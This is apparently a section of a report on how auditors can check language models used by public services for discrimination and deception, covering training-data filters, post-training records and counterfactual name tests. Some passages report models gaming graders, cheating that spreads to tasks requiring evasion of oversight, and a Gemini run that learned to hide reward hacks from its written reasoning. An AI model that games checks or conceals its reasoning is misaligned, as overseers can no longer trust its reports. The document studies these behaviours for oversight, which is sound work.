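Even when filters remove equal shares of text about different groups, the kind of content they remove can differ. For Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which may be what the developer intended. Removing women's health advice would be more worrying, and an auditor can only find out whether that happened by reading the rejected text. The quality classifiers were also poor at removing harmful text. The one based on Wikipedia kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the other filters had flagged.

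Stranisci and colleagues (2026) found a starker difference. Among sentences that at least one of the study's four filters had flagged, the blocklist of sexual terms flagged 77% of those that mention transgender people and 49% of those that mention people who are not transgender. The 77% therefore does not mean that a developer would lose three quarters of all text about transgender people. The blocklist of slurs showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 5.7% of those that mention people who are not transgender.

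The same team asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters had flagged. The team deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two students are a small panel, so the exact figure means little. Still, the result suggests these filters remove a lot of text that a careful reader would keep.

Language and quality filters can also disadvantage people based on where they live and what they do. Lucy and colleagues tested ten such filters on pages that had already passed another check for English. One language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some pages contained foreign names of people, places or products, which the identifier mistook for another language, while others did mix languages. Pages from Asia still got the lowest language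 scores after the team allowed for differences in topic and length.

Quality classifiers gave higher scores to pages on the subjects of their reference collections. One based partly on Reddit links scored game developers' pages high and home inspectors' pages low, and pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower across all the reference-based filters. The filters mostly scored individuals' pages above those of organisations, although the team had expected organisations' polished pages to score higher. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with the scores of its pages.

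A filter may affect how well a model handles a group's language even if nobody designed the filter with that group in mind. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, tested whether a small model's ability to predict each slang term was related to the scores that the corpus's filters gave to text containing the term. The model was worse at predicting terms whose text scored low for quality, but its performance had no significant relationship with toxicity scores. This is only a correlation, but an auditor who checked only the toxicity filter could have missed the more likely cause.

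### Why the auditor needs the rejected text

In a hypothetical corpus, one million documents mention group A and 50 million do not, so the group's share is 1.96%. A filter removes 30% of the documents that mention the group and 6% of the others, leaving 700,000 and 47 million. The group's share falls by a quarter, to 1.47%.

An auditor who has only the kept corpus can measure the 1.47%, but can't tell whether the filter caused it. The web might already have contained 1.47%, or the developer might have collected pages from the wrong sites. The developer could also truthfully report that the filter removed just 6.5% of all documents. To find the 30% and the 6%, the auditor needs the rejected documents or the original collection.

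The auditor also needs the code and thresholds, because the same classifier can give very different results at different settings. Lucy and colleagues list one language identifier that developers have used with a minimum score of 0.50 for one corpus and 0.65 for another. If the filter relies on a commercial classifier, the auditor needs the version the developer used, since the supplier may have changed it. Ideally the developer would also log which step rejected each document, because a document could have failed several steps.

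None of this has to be very expensive. To detect a difference as large as 30% against 6%, an auditor could run the filter over 400 random documents of each kind from the original collection. The margins of error would be roughly 4.5 and 2.3 percentage points. If the developer has discarded the rejected text, the auditor could run the same code on a fresh sample from Common Crawl. This would be second best because the sample would not include the developer's licensed data or reproduce the web as it was when the developer collected it.

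A higher removal rate for text about group A is not in itself discrimination. Removing the text may help the group if much of it was abuse, but if it came mostly from advice forums, the model has lost material that might have benefited members of the group. In either case, the effect on claimants depends on whether the change in the corpus changes the model's answers.

### Whether the data predicts behaviour

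The cleanest way to learn how some text affects a model is to train two models that differ only in whether the corpus included it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) used this method to test filters. Models trained on text that had passed a toxicity filter wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity. A council that wanted a model to spot abusive messages might therefore be worse off with the filtered one. Quality filters improved results on nearly all tasks despite leaving less text to train on, which helps explain why developers are reluctant to give them up.

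In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that contained particular grammar or facts. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, accuracy in telling correct sentences from incorrect ones fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So the original models had learned this rule mostly from the removed sentences.

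The results for facts were different. For each fact a model had learned, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the team removed every sentence that mentioned both names, or every sentence that mentioned either if the names were rarer. Accuracy on facts with reasonable support in the corpus fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia. The models seem to have inferred many answers from related facts and from how common each name was. Removing text also corrected some answers. For example, a model that had named the wrong Czech capital could pick Prague once the sentences about Warsaw were gone.

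These models were small and got only about a fifth of the facts right to begin with, so larger ones may depend on particular documents differently. But an auditor should be wary of concluding that a model lacks information about a benefit because the corpus barely mentions it, or that the model will answer correctly because the corpus includes the official page.

In *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, Majithia and Simperl (2024) tested how much language models depend on British government web pages for answers about welfare. They had no access to the developers' corpora and could not retrain the models, so they used unlearning, a form of fine-tuning that makes a model worse at predicting chosen text while trying to preserve everything else. They chose about 20 pages on benefits such as Universal Credit and Child Benefit, and asked five small models 18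 questions about welfare before and after unlearning.

Knowledge errors rose by 42.6% on average. They rose most on questions about how one benefit affects another and barely changed on questions about mental health support for veterans. The researchers attribute the small change to the many other websites that cover veterans' mental health, and they found that answers worsened less when a web search returned more non-government pages with the answer. If they are right, government pages matter most for the obscure rules that claimants have trouble finding elsewhere.

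But unlearning is an imperfect substitute for retraining. It can damage what a model learned about Universal Credit from newspapers as well as from the official pages, which would exaggerate the pages' importance. A control question about American welfare showed no such damage, but one question can't rule it out. A single researcher also marked all the answers. The 42.6% is best treated as a sign that the pages matter, without putting much weight on the exact figure.

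Majithia and Simperl also tested the corpora from the outside, by asking models for figures from data.gov.uk, the government's open data site. The models reproduced almost none of them, and the researchers concluded that the site was not in the training data. That conclusion seems too strong, because most of the models also failed to reproduce widely published figures such as the Bank of England's interest rate. An auditor therefore can't treat a model's failure to reproduce something as proof that it wasn't in the training data.

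### Traits that the text does not show

An auditor who read all the training data could still miss the source of a behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model began to name owls as its favourite animal much more often, though its new training data never mentioned them. The researchers got similar results with harmful tendencies. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, which suggests that the numbers carried a pattern specific to that model rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode.

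A word search, a toxicity classifier or a human reader would find nothing wrong with such data. A record of which model generated it would help, and in the European summary of training content, developers are asked to name the models that produced their synthetic data. The experiments used fine-tuning on text from a closely related model, so they do not establish that ordinary AI-written web pages pass on traits in the same way when they are part of a pretraining corpus.

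### Whether the first corpus is the right place to look

Some researchers think auditors should concentrate on task-specific data, such as the documents a service retrieves to answer a question, rather than on the training corpus. Mahari and South argued in *Transparency by Design for Large Language Models* (2023) that initial training mainly gives a model a general ability with language, so most errors in the corpus are harmless. Errors in task-specific data do more damage because there is less of this data and it affects the output more directly. A public body can also correct a retrieved page in minutes, whereas correcting the corpus may mean retraining the model.

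This is largely persuasive for factual errors. If the benefits chatbot gives an outdated rule, the auditor should look first at the agency's document collection, which is small, searchable and under the agency's control. The models in Majithia and Simperl's experiment answered from memory, whereas a service that retrieves the right official page should depend much less on whether that page was in the training corpus. The corpus matters again if the search fails, because the model may then fall back on what it learned in training.

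The argument is much weaker for discrimination. Mahari and South make an exception for systematic errors that give rise to bias, which are the errors a discrimination audit is meant to find. If Emily Clarke and Fatima Hussain ask the same question and the search returns the same page on backdating, but only one of them learns about the rule, the page can't be the cause of the difference. If the system prompt isn't the cause either, the most likely source is the corpus or the post-training. The removal experiments described here measured grammar, facts and toxicity, and none tested whether changing the corpus would make a model treat the two women differently.

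## Inspecting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The difference between Emily Clarke's and Fatima Hussain's answers could also come from post-training. Post-training uses far less text than pre-training, and developers choose most of its text for a purpose, so an auditor could read a useful share of it. However, commercial developers usually keep this text private.

### How post-training works and what records it leaves

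Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers, written by people or generated by another model, and trains the model on them with the same loss as in pretraining, usually computed only on the answer's tokens. This leaves a set of examples and often written instructions for the people who produced them.

Next, the developer may train a reward model on preference pairs, in which a rater has picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training minimises

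L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one and r the score. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the reward model is predicting an 88% chance that a rater would choose it. The formula depends only on the difference between two answers to one prompt, so scores for different prompts have no common scale.

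In a widely used reinforcement learning method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt. The strength of the push for each answer is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is the answer's score, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It therefore leaves no scorer for an auditor to test.

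Some tasks don't need human raters. A program can check a sum or run code, and a second model can grade longer answers against a written rubric. Some developers also write general rules of behaviour and have a model judge answers against them. Throughout post-training, developers normally save intermediate versions of the model and log the scores.

The table shows how an auditor of the invented benefits chatbot could use each record.

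| Record | Question about discrimination | Question about deception |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | Do the answers explain backdating equally well to people with English and foreign names? | Do any answers deny the three-month rule or present guesses as facts? |
| Rater instructions | How should raters treat dialect or a mention of disability? | Do the instructions put confidence or brevity above accuracy? |
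| Rater demographics | Whose taste determined what counts as polite or helpful? | Did the raters know enough about British benefits to spot a false answer? |
| Preference pairs | Did raters prefer shorter answers to questions in imperfect English? | How often did a confident wrong answer beat a hesitant right one? |
| Reward model | Does changing the claimant's name change which answer scores best? | Does a false denial outscore the true answer? |
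| Grader code and rubrics | Does the grader reward short sessions, at the expense of people who type slowly? | Can the model score well without doing the task? |
| Written behaviour rules | Which differences in treatment did the developer intend? | When may the model withhold information? |
| Saved versions | After which stage did the difference between Clarke and Hussain appear? | After which stage did replies begin to contradict the working notes? |
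| Training logs | Did the difference follow a change in the data or the reward? | Did the developer penalise what the model wrote in its notes? |

Public information about raters is especially scarce. In Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the section on crowd workers is less than a page long.

### Whether stereotypes come from the first training

Researchers can find out when a bias arose by running the same test on successive saved versions of a model. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, testing more than 780 versions of models with up to 13 billion weights. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one description, such as Italy being full of "lazy" or "diligent" people, and counted how often the model gave the stereotype the higher probability. A score of 50% would mean no overall preference.

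In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply during roughly the first 7% of initial training and then changed little through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic graders. The model's preferences also correlated with how often the words appeared together in the corpus, which supports counting such associations there.

The team then tested whether post-training had changed how the models produced these preferences. They added noise to the words that named the group, which weakened the preference, and then restored the internal activations at one point in the model. In the versions from before and after post-training, activations copied from the other version restored about as much of the preference as the version's own did. Post-training seems to have left the mechanism largely intact, but it changed the strength of some stereotypes. Those about professions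 became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

An auditor should be careful when comparing models from separate training runs. Yahia and colleagues tested ten models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Overall scores on one benchmark varied by about 4 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. A developer could therefore change a filter, train again and see an improvement that was due to chance.

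To study safety, a team at Google DeepMind took saved versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, gave them supervised fine-tuning alone, and compared them with the released models. The results were very similar on tests of harmful answers, needless refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks. An auditor of these models may therefore want to spend more time on the fine-tuning examples than on the reinforcement learning records. The team warns against applying this finding to other developers' models, and other researchers have found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases cheating.

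### Biased reward models

There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can increase unequal treatment when it relies on a reward model. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male. They kept 1,737 pairs for which the answer should be the same, such as requests for cooking instructions. A widely used type of reward model then scored the same answer to both prompts in each pair. It gave the answer a higher score when the person was described as white in 69.0% of the race comparisons, and when the person was described as male in 73.8% of the gender comparisons.

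These percentages are a poor guide to what the model would learn in training. Suppose that a full explanation of backdating scores 5 for Clarke and a brief one scores 4, while for Hussain they score 4.7 and 3.7. GRPO compares scores only among answers to the same prompt, so the 0.3-point penalty for Hussain cancels out and training favours the full explanation for both women. But if the scores for Hussain were 4 and 4.2, training would teach the model to give her the brief one.

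Demir and colleagues separated the two effects. White and male prompts had a constant advantage of about 0.24 points, which does not affect GRPO training. Answers also scored higher under the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus is smaller, but GRPO can pass it on to the trained model because the bonus rewards answers tailored to the demographic group.

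The researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people, then applied reinforcement learning with the reward model. The model's answers became more helpful overall, but its yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans depended more on the person's race or gender, and its written answers contained more stereotypes and changes of tone. The researchers tried four ways of reducing the effect, all of which slowed the growth in bias but did not prevent it.

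This can be consistent with the finding that stereotypes barely change after the first training, because Yahia and colleagues measured the probability a model assigns to sentences, while Demir and colleagues measured the text and decisions it produces. Post-training could leave an association intact and still change how often it affects an answer. The OLMo models were also trained with preference pairs and automatic graders, without the kind of reward model that Demir and colleagues used. An auditor who wants to know why Hussain got a worse answer therefore can't rule out post-training just because stereotypes form early.

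A reward model's average bias score can also hide biases that point in opposite directions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models that can score answers and studied five leading reward models in depth. These five tended to score stereotypes about race and religion lower than their opposites, but stereotypes about gender and profession higher. The differences could cancel out to an overall score near zero. Across 24 models with published results on a standard benchmark, a higher rank was correlated with scoring against racial stereotypes (0.56) but not against gender stereotypes (−0.37). A developer's claim to use a top-ranked reward model is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

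The five models were also relatively poor at recognising discriminatory answers. Four of them preferred the safe answer to the discriminatory one in 76% to 86% of pairs, compared with 91% to 96% for pairs about dangerous information.

An auditor needs the reward model, or at least the name of the language model it was built from, as well as the preference pairs it learned from. Developers build a reward model by adapting an existing language model, and it can keep some of that model's tendencies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and scored every possible one-token answer. Models built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Llama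 to words about individual achievement, such as "success". This difference is harmless in itself, but it appeared even when the preference data and training method were the same, so an auditor could not have found it by inspecting the pairs alone.

The pairs also carry biases. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched several demographic groups' opinions poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Instructing them to favour a particular group's views did not fully solve this. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models also give higher scores to phrasing typical of certain families of language models, probably because those families wrote many of the answers in popular preference datasets. Records of who or what wrote each answer would help an auditor tell whether a reward model scores an answer highly for its quality or for its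 familiar style.

### Adapting a model for an agency

A vendor might adapt a model for a benefits agency by fine-tuning it on a few thousand past conversations. Such narrow training can also change the model's behaviour on other subjects, so retesting only its answers about benefits could miss those changes.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. The rate of successful cheating then rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where cheating did serious harm. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate on tasks where cheating required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for cheating to spread from one kind of task to another.

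Another experiment used programming tasks from a real company's training process. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on artificial documents, then applied reinforcement learning. Once the model learned to exploit the graders, its behaviour got worse on all six of the researchers' tests of broader misconduct.

Both experiments involved cheating, and training on ordinary letters about housing benefit is unlikely to have such dramatic effects. But an agency's past conversations may contain bad habits that it did not mean to teach the model. If staff gave brief answers to people who wrote in poor English, or closed difficult cases to meet a target, training on those conversations would teach the model to do the same. Auditors also have reason to ask which model generated any artificial examples, because in the experiment with owls and number sequences, a preference passed from one model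 to another through data that contained no mention of it.

Once a vendor fine-tunes a model, the developer's test results come from a different version than the one claimants use. The auditor therefore needs the vendor's fine-tuning examples and access to the model before and after fine-tuning, and should run the full set of tests on both versions. The evidence may be split between two companies, since the vendor has the agency's examples while the developer has the reward model and the earlier training records.

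### The penalty on Gemini's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor may detect a lie by comparing that reasoning with the reply, as with the benefits chatbot's reasoning about backdating. This evidence is useful only if training has not taught the model to leave out reasoning that would reveal a lie.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut, often called a reward hack, is a way to get a high score without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. The penalty was meant to make the model take fewer shortcuts, but the model could also reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning them in its reasoning.

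The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

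A rough calculation shows how misleading the 61% could be. It assumes that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned 89. By the end it would have taken 126 and mentioned about 80. The number of mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only a tenth, while the number of unmentioned ones would have quadrupled, from 11 to about 46.

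An auditor who read only the reasoning would probably have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. One who also examined the solutions could have noticed the extra shortcuts, but would not have known why the model mentioned them less often. The model might have been reasoning more briefly, or might have learned the shortcuts so well that it no longer needed to work them out. Google could identify the likely cause because it knew that the penalty had applied to the reasoning, and had a comparable run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

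Auditors who know that training penalised a model's reasoning should be less willing to treat reasoning that shows no misconduct as evidence of honesty on any subject, not just the shortcuts. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An outside auditor would need the training configuration to check that a developer had followed such a policy, because the finished model has no record of it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a forum post that quotes Google's figures, adds that Gemini models have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do. If so, it may be particularly important to know how Google trained them.

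### The minimum records to request

An auditor who is investigating discrimination or deception should request at least:

- a list of the post-training stages in order, with the method, data and reward used in each, and whether any grader could see the model's reasoning;
- a random sample of the fine-tuning examples and preference pairs, the ability to search the rest, and the source of each answer;
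- the instructions to raters, including earlier versions, and summary figures on who the raters were;
- the means to score chosen answers with the reward model;
- the grader code, rubrics and written behaviour rules;
- the ability to query the versions saved after the first training, after supervised fine-tuning and at release, as well as those before and after any adaptation by a vendor;
- the training logs, with a list of known errors and what the developer did about them.

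The saved versions have to exist when the auditor asks for them, so a public body should require the developer to keep them. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, so storing even five versions would cost very little compared with training the model.

Developers have a reasonable case for treating much of this material as a trade secret. Preference pairs are expensive to collect, and a competitor could use leaked pairs or a leaked reward model to train its own model. But an auditor doesn't need a copy of either. The developer could let the auditor submit answers for the reward model to score and read samples of the preference pairs on the developer's premises. Developers have a weaker case for keeping a plain list of training stages secret, and such a list would have been enough to reveal the penalty on the reasoning.

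Developers may also worry that publishing a rubric would turn contested judgments into an official standard. Demir and colleagues plan to release their prompt pairs but withhold their evaluation rubrics, partly because people disagree about when a person's race or gender should affect an answer. That is a good reason for caution about publishing rubrics, but an auditor could still examine them in confidence.

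Rater privacy is a harder problem. Ethnicity, disability and religion are sensitive personal information, and in a small team, age, sex and country together could identify someone even without a name. Summary figures that leave out very small groups would protect the raters, but they would not show whether disabled raters, for example, preferred different answers to questions about disability benefits. The developer could instead run the auditor's analysis on its own computers and release only the totals. That works only if somebody recorded the demographics, and where a contractor hired the raters, the developer may never have received them. Without that data, the auditor could pay a new and more varied group to judge a sample of the same pairs, and see how often they disagree with the original choices.

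## Testing for discrimination with controlled inputs

An auditor who gets none of these training records can still test how the finished model treats people. In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes only a personal characteristic in an input and compares the outputs. For the benefits chatbot, the auditor asks about backdating in the same words, once as Emily Clarke and once as Fatima Hussain, then repeats this with many other questions and names. Because nothing else differs, the name must have caused any difference larger than the model's ordinary random variation.

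### Four measures that can disagree

Suppose the agency also has a model that recommends whether to approve claims, and the auditor tests n files, each in a Clarke version and a Hussain version. Let p₁ be the approval rate for Clarke and p₂ the rate for Hussain. Let b be the number of files that the model approves only for Clarke, and c the number it approves only for Hussain. Auditors commonly use four measures:

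- **Difference in favourable outcomes:** p₁ − p₂, which for paired files equals (b − c) / n.
- **Ratio of selection rates:** p₂ / p₁, with the less successful group on top. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.
- **Difference in error rates:** for wrongful refusals, P(refused | entitled, Hussain) − P(refused | entitled, Clarke). The auditor needs to know the right answer for every file.
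- **Rate of changed answers:** (b + c) / n.

The table shows results for three invented models, each tested on 1,000 files.

| Model | Approved as Clarke | Approved as Hussain | Difference | Ratio | Gap in wrongful refusals | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 1.00 | 0 points | 20% |
| Y | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 1.00 | 10 points | 10% |
| Z | 4% | 2% | 2 points | 0.50 | 50 points | 2% |

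Model X makes the same number of mistakes under both names, but it gives a different answer on one file in five when the name changes. Model Y refuses 15% of the entitled files under Hussain and 5% under Clarke, but its approval rates are equal because it also wrongly approves more files under Hussain. Model Z handles a hardship payment for which only 40 of the 1,000 files qualify. It refuses half of the entitled files under Hussain, but its approval rates for the two names differ by only two percentage points.

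Auditors have to choose the measure of discrimination before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that passes or fails any of these models. Where a claim has a right answer, the most useful single measure is probably the difference between groups in the rate of wrongful refusals.

### How many cases a test needs

If the Clarke and Hussain files are separate samples, the number needed in each group is

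n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The auditor needs about 4,350 files per group to have an 80% chance (z = 0.84) of detecting a gap between approval rates of 50% and 47%, while limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5% (z = 1.96).

Testing the same file in both versions is far more efficient, because differences between files cancel out. If 5% of the pairs flip in Clarke's favour and 2% in Hussain's, the gap is again three points, but

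n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.02) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 610 pairs.

That is 1,220 answers instead of 8,700. The saving shrinks if the model changes its answers more often.

To analyse the pairs, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which ignores every pair with matching answers:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the name. The model's decision changed in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. This gives a χ² of about 186, and any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. By the formula for pairs, roughly 1,000 pairs would have been enough to detect this gap of 2.1 points, but the 0.67-point gap they found in a newer Google model would need about 4,000.

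An auditor who makes 20 comparisons at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the model treats everyone alike, so comparing many groups requires a stricter threshold. A test with 50 files would rarely detect a difference, so a result of "no significant difference" doesn't establish equal treatment. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap would be tolerable, then check whether the confidence interval rules out a gap of that size.

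### Men's and women's care records

The most relevant counterfactual test for British public services is probably the one in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). It used real social care records to examine whether models summarise the same needs differently for a man and a woman.

The records came from a London council and dated from 2010 to 2020. Rickman took the pen portraits of 200 to 500 words that social workers write when they assess an older person's needs, and excluded any that would not describe a comparable situation if the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to correct the spelling and write a version of each text with the sex swapped. Software checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and, apart from words like "man" and "woman", the same number of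 words in each. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

Four models then summarised both versions at six different length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024, and the other two, BART and T5, from 2019. The standard was counterfactual fairness, which requires that

P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | A = a, X = x)

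for every possible output y. Here Ŷ is the model's output, A the person's sex, a′ the other sex and X everything else about the person. In words, changing the sex should leave the probability of every output the same.

Nobody can check every possible summary, so Rickman compared three features of the text. Two sentiment classifiers scored how positive each sentence was; Rickman discarded a third because it scored the original notes differently when only the sex changed. Rickman used word lists to measure how often the summaries mentioned physical health, mental health and physical appearance, and how often they used subjective language. Statistical tests compared the frequency of individual words, with a correction for the number of tests.

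Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women, while Gemma's showed the most. Gemma's summaries of men contained about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man was described as having "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman as having "health complications". A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented diagnoses in all the summaries, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's conditions rather than making up men's.

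Gemma's summaries of men were also more negative in tone. But councils allocate care according to need, so the person whose illnesses are left out of the summary is more likely to lose out. An auditor who relied on the sentiment score alone might have missed this and concluded that the model was biased against men. Rickman did not test whether social workers who read the summaries would have offered women less care.

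Real notes mattered because what a model leaves out of a summary depends on the mixture of diagnoses, family details and practical arrangements in the original, and an auditor who invents notes has to guess at that mixture. But using real notes meant that Rickman had to work on secure hardware with limited memory, which ruled out longer notes, and could not publish the records. Rickman released about 400 synthetic notes instead, and tests on these gave results similar to those from the real notes for both Gemma and Llama 3. Other auditors could therefore reasonably start with synthetic notes, though it took a comparison with real ones to show that they were an adequate substitute.

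Both 2024 models are now old and were small even then. But they behaved very differently despite being similar in size and age, so a council still can't rely on a test of a model other than the one it uses.

### Hiring decisions and requests for help

Researchers have run many more counterfactual tests on hiring, where the method began with economists sending employers fictitious applications under different names. A large American experiment published in 2022 found that applications with white-sounding names got callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, had a slightly larger gap in the same direction. Gao and colleagues tested 13 later models, and each either had no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. An auditor who looks only for discrimination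 against Black applicants and women would miss these gaps, and it is just as unlawful for a public body to disadvantage white applicants or men.

Simple prompts like these can miss larger gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they used short hiring prompts that included instructions not to discriminate. When they added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. One model's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Removing the careers page's diversity language, which the researchers suspected was the cause, made little difference.

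The effects of changing the prompt were hard to predict. The racial gap disappeared when three leading commercial models had to reason in writing before deciding, but it returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the written reasoning didn't help detect the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the candidate's race or sex, with no acknowledgment of either in its written reasoning. A benefits agency should therefore test its model with the full system prompt, typical documents and real eligibility rules, and shouldn't assume that an instruction to be fair has worked.

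Requests for financial help are closer to what a benefits agency handles. For *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) wrote 600 appeals for help with rent, medical costs or education and gave them to 14 models. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white claimants. When they ranked several appeals together, they placed Asian claimants slightly lower than white claimants, and Black claimants about the same as white claimants.

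The models also divided $10,000 among several claimants. When the appeals differed only in the names, nearly all the models split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. The average gap rose to $121 when the appeals also described different situations, which disguised the test. Some of that increase may be noise, because varied appeals produce larger chance differences, and Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so opposite gaps didn't cancel out.

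The stated cause of the need mattered much more. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused it. This could disadvantage people with a particular disability if they more often describe their problems in ways that sound self-inflicted, and tests that only swap names would not detect it.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict the finding that realistic detail can bring out bias, because they used minimal prompts and mostly switched reasoning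 off.

They also checked what their test could detect by adding artificial gaps to the triage rankings. The test measured an added gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. With extra data, they could rule out a penalty as large as 0.067 positions, the largest in Lukk's rankings, for hiring but not for lending or triage.

### Names, wording and free text

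Critics of name tests object that a name is a poor stand-in for a group, because it also suggests class, age and foreignness, and a model may not recognise it as the researcher intended. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled race through names, African American dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement. Names and earlier conversations produced almost no average gap between Black and white users, while dialect and direct statements often did. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, the direction of the gap also depended on the signal.

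It isn't obvious which signal of a person's group makes the strictest test. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that models expressed positive views of African Americans when asked directly but attached very negative traits to people who wrote in African American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports the opposite, with more bias when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when the person used it. Names also reveal almost nothing about disability and only roughly indicate age. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds in English and Dutch tests that stated people's ages.

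It is best to test several signals of identity, including real people's writing. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed real conversations by 1,396 people before questions on subjects such as eligibility for American government benefits. Each question contained all the relevant facts. Both models tested, Llama 3 and Qwen3, were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified than to tell men. Using real conversations is more realistic than swapping a name but less controlled, because the conversations differ in subject as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity. An auditor could use real writing to find possible problems and controlled swaps to confirm them. A British auditor would also need British names and dialects, since most of these tests used American ones.

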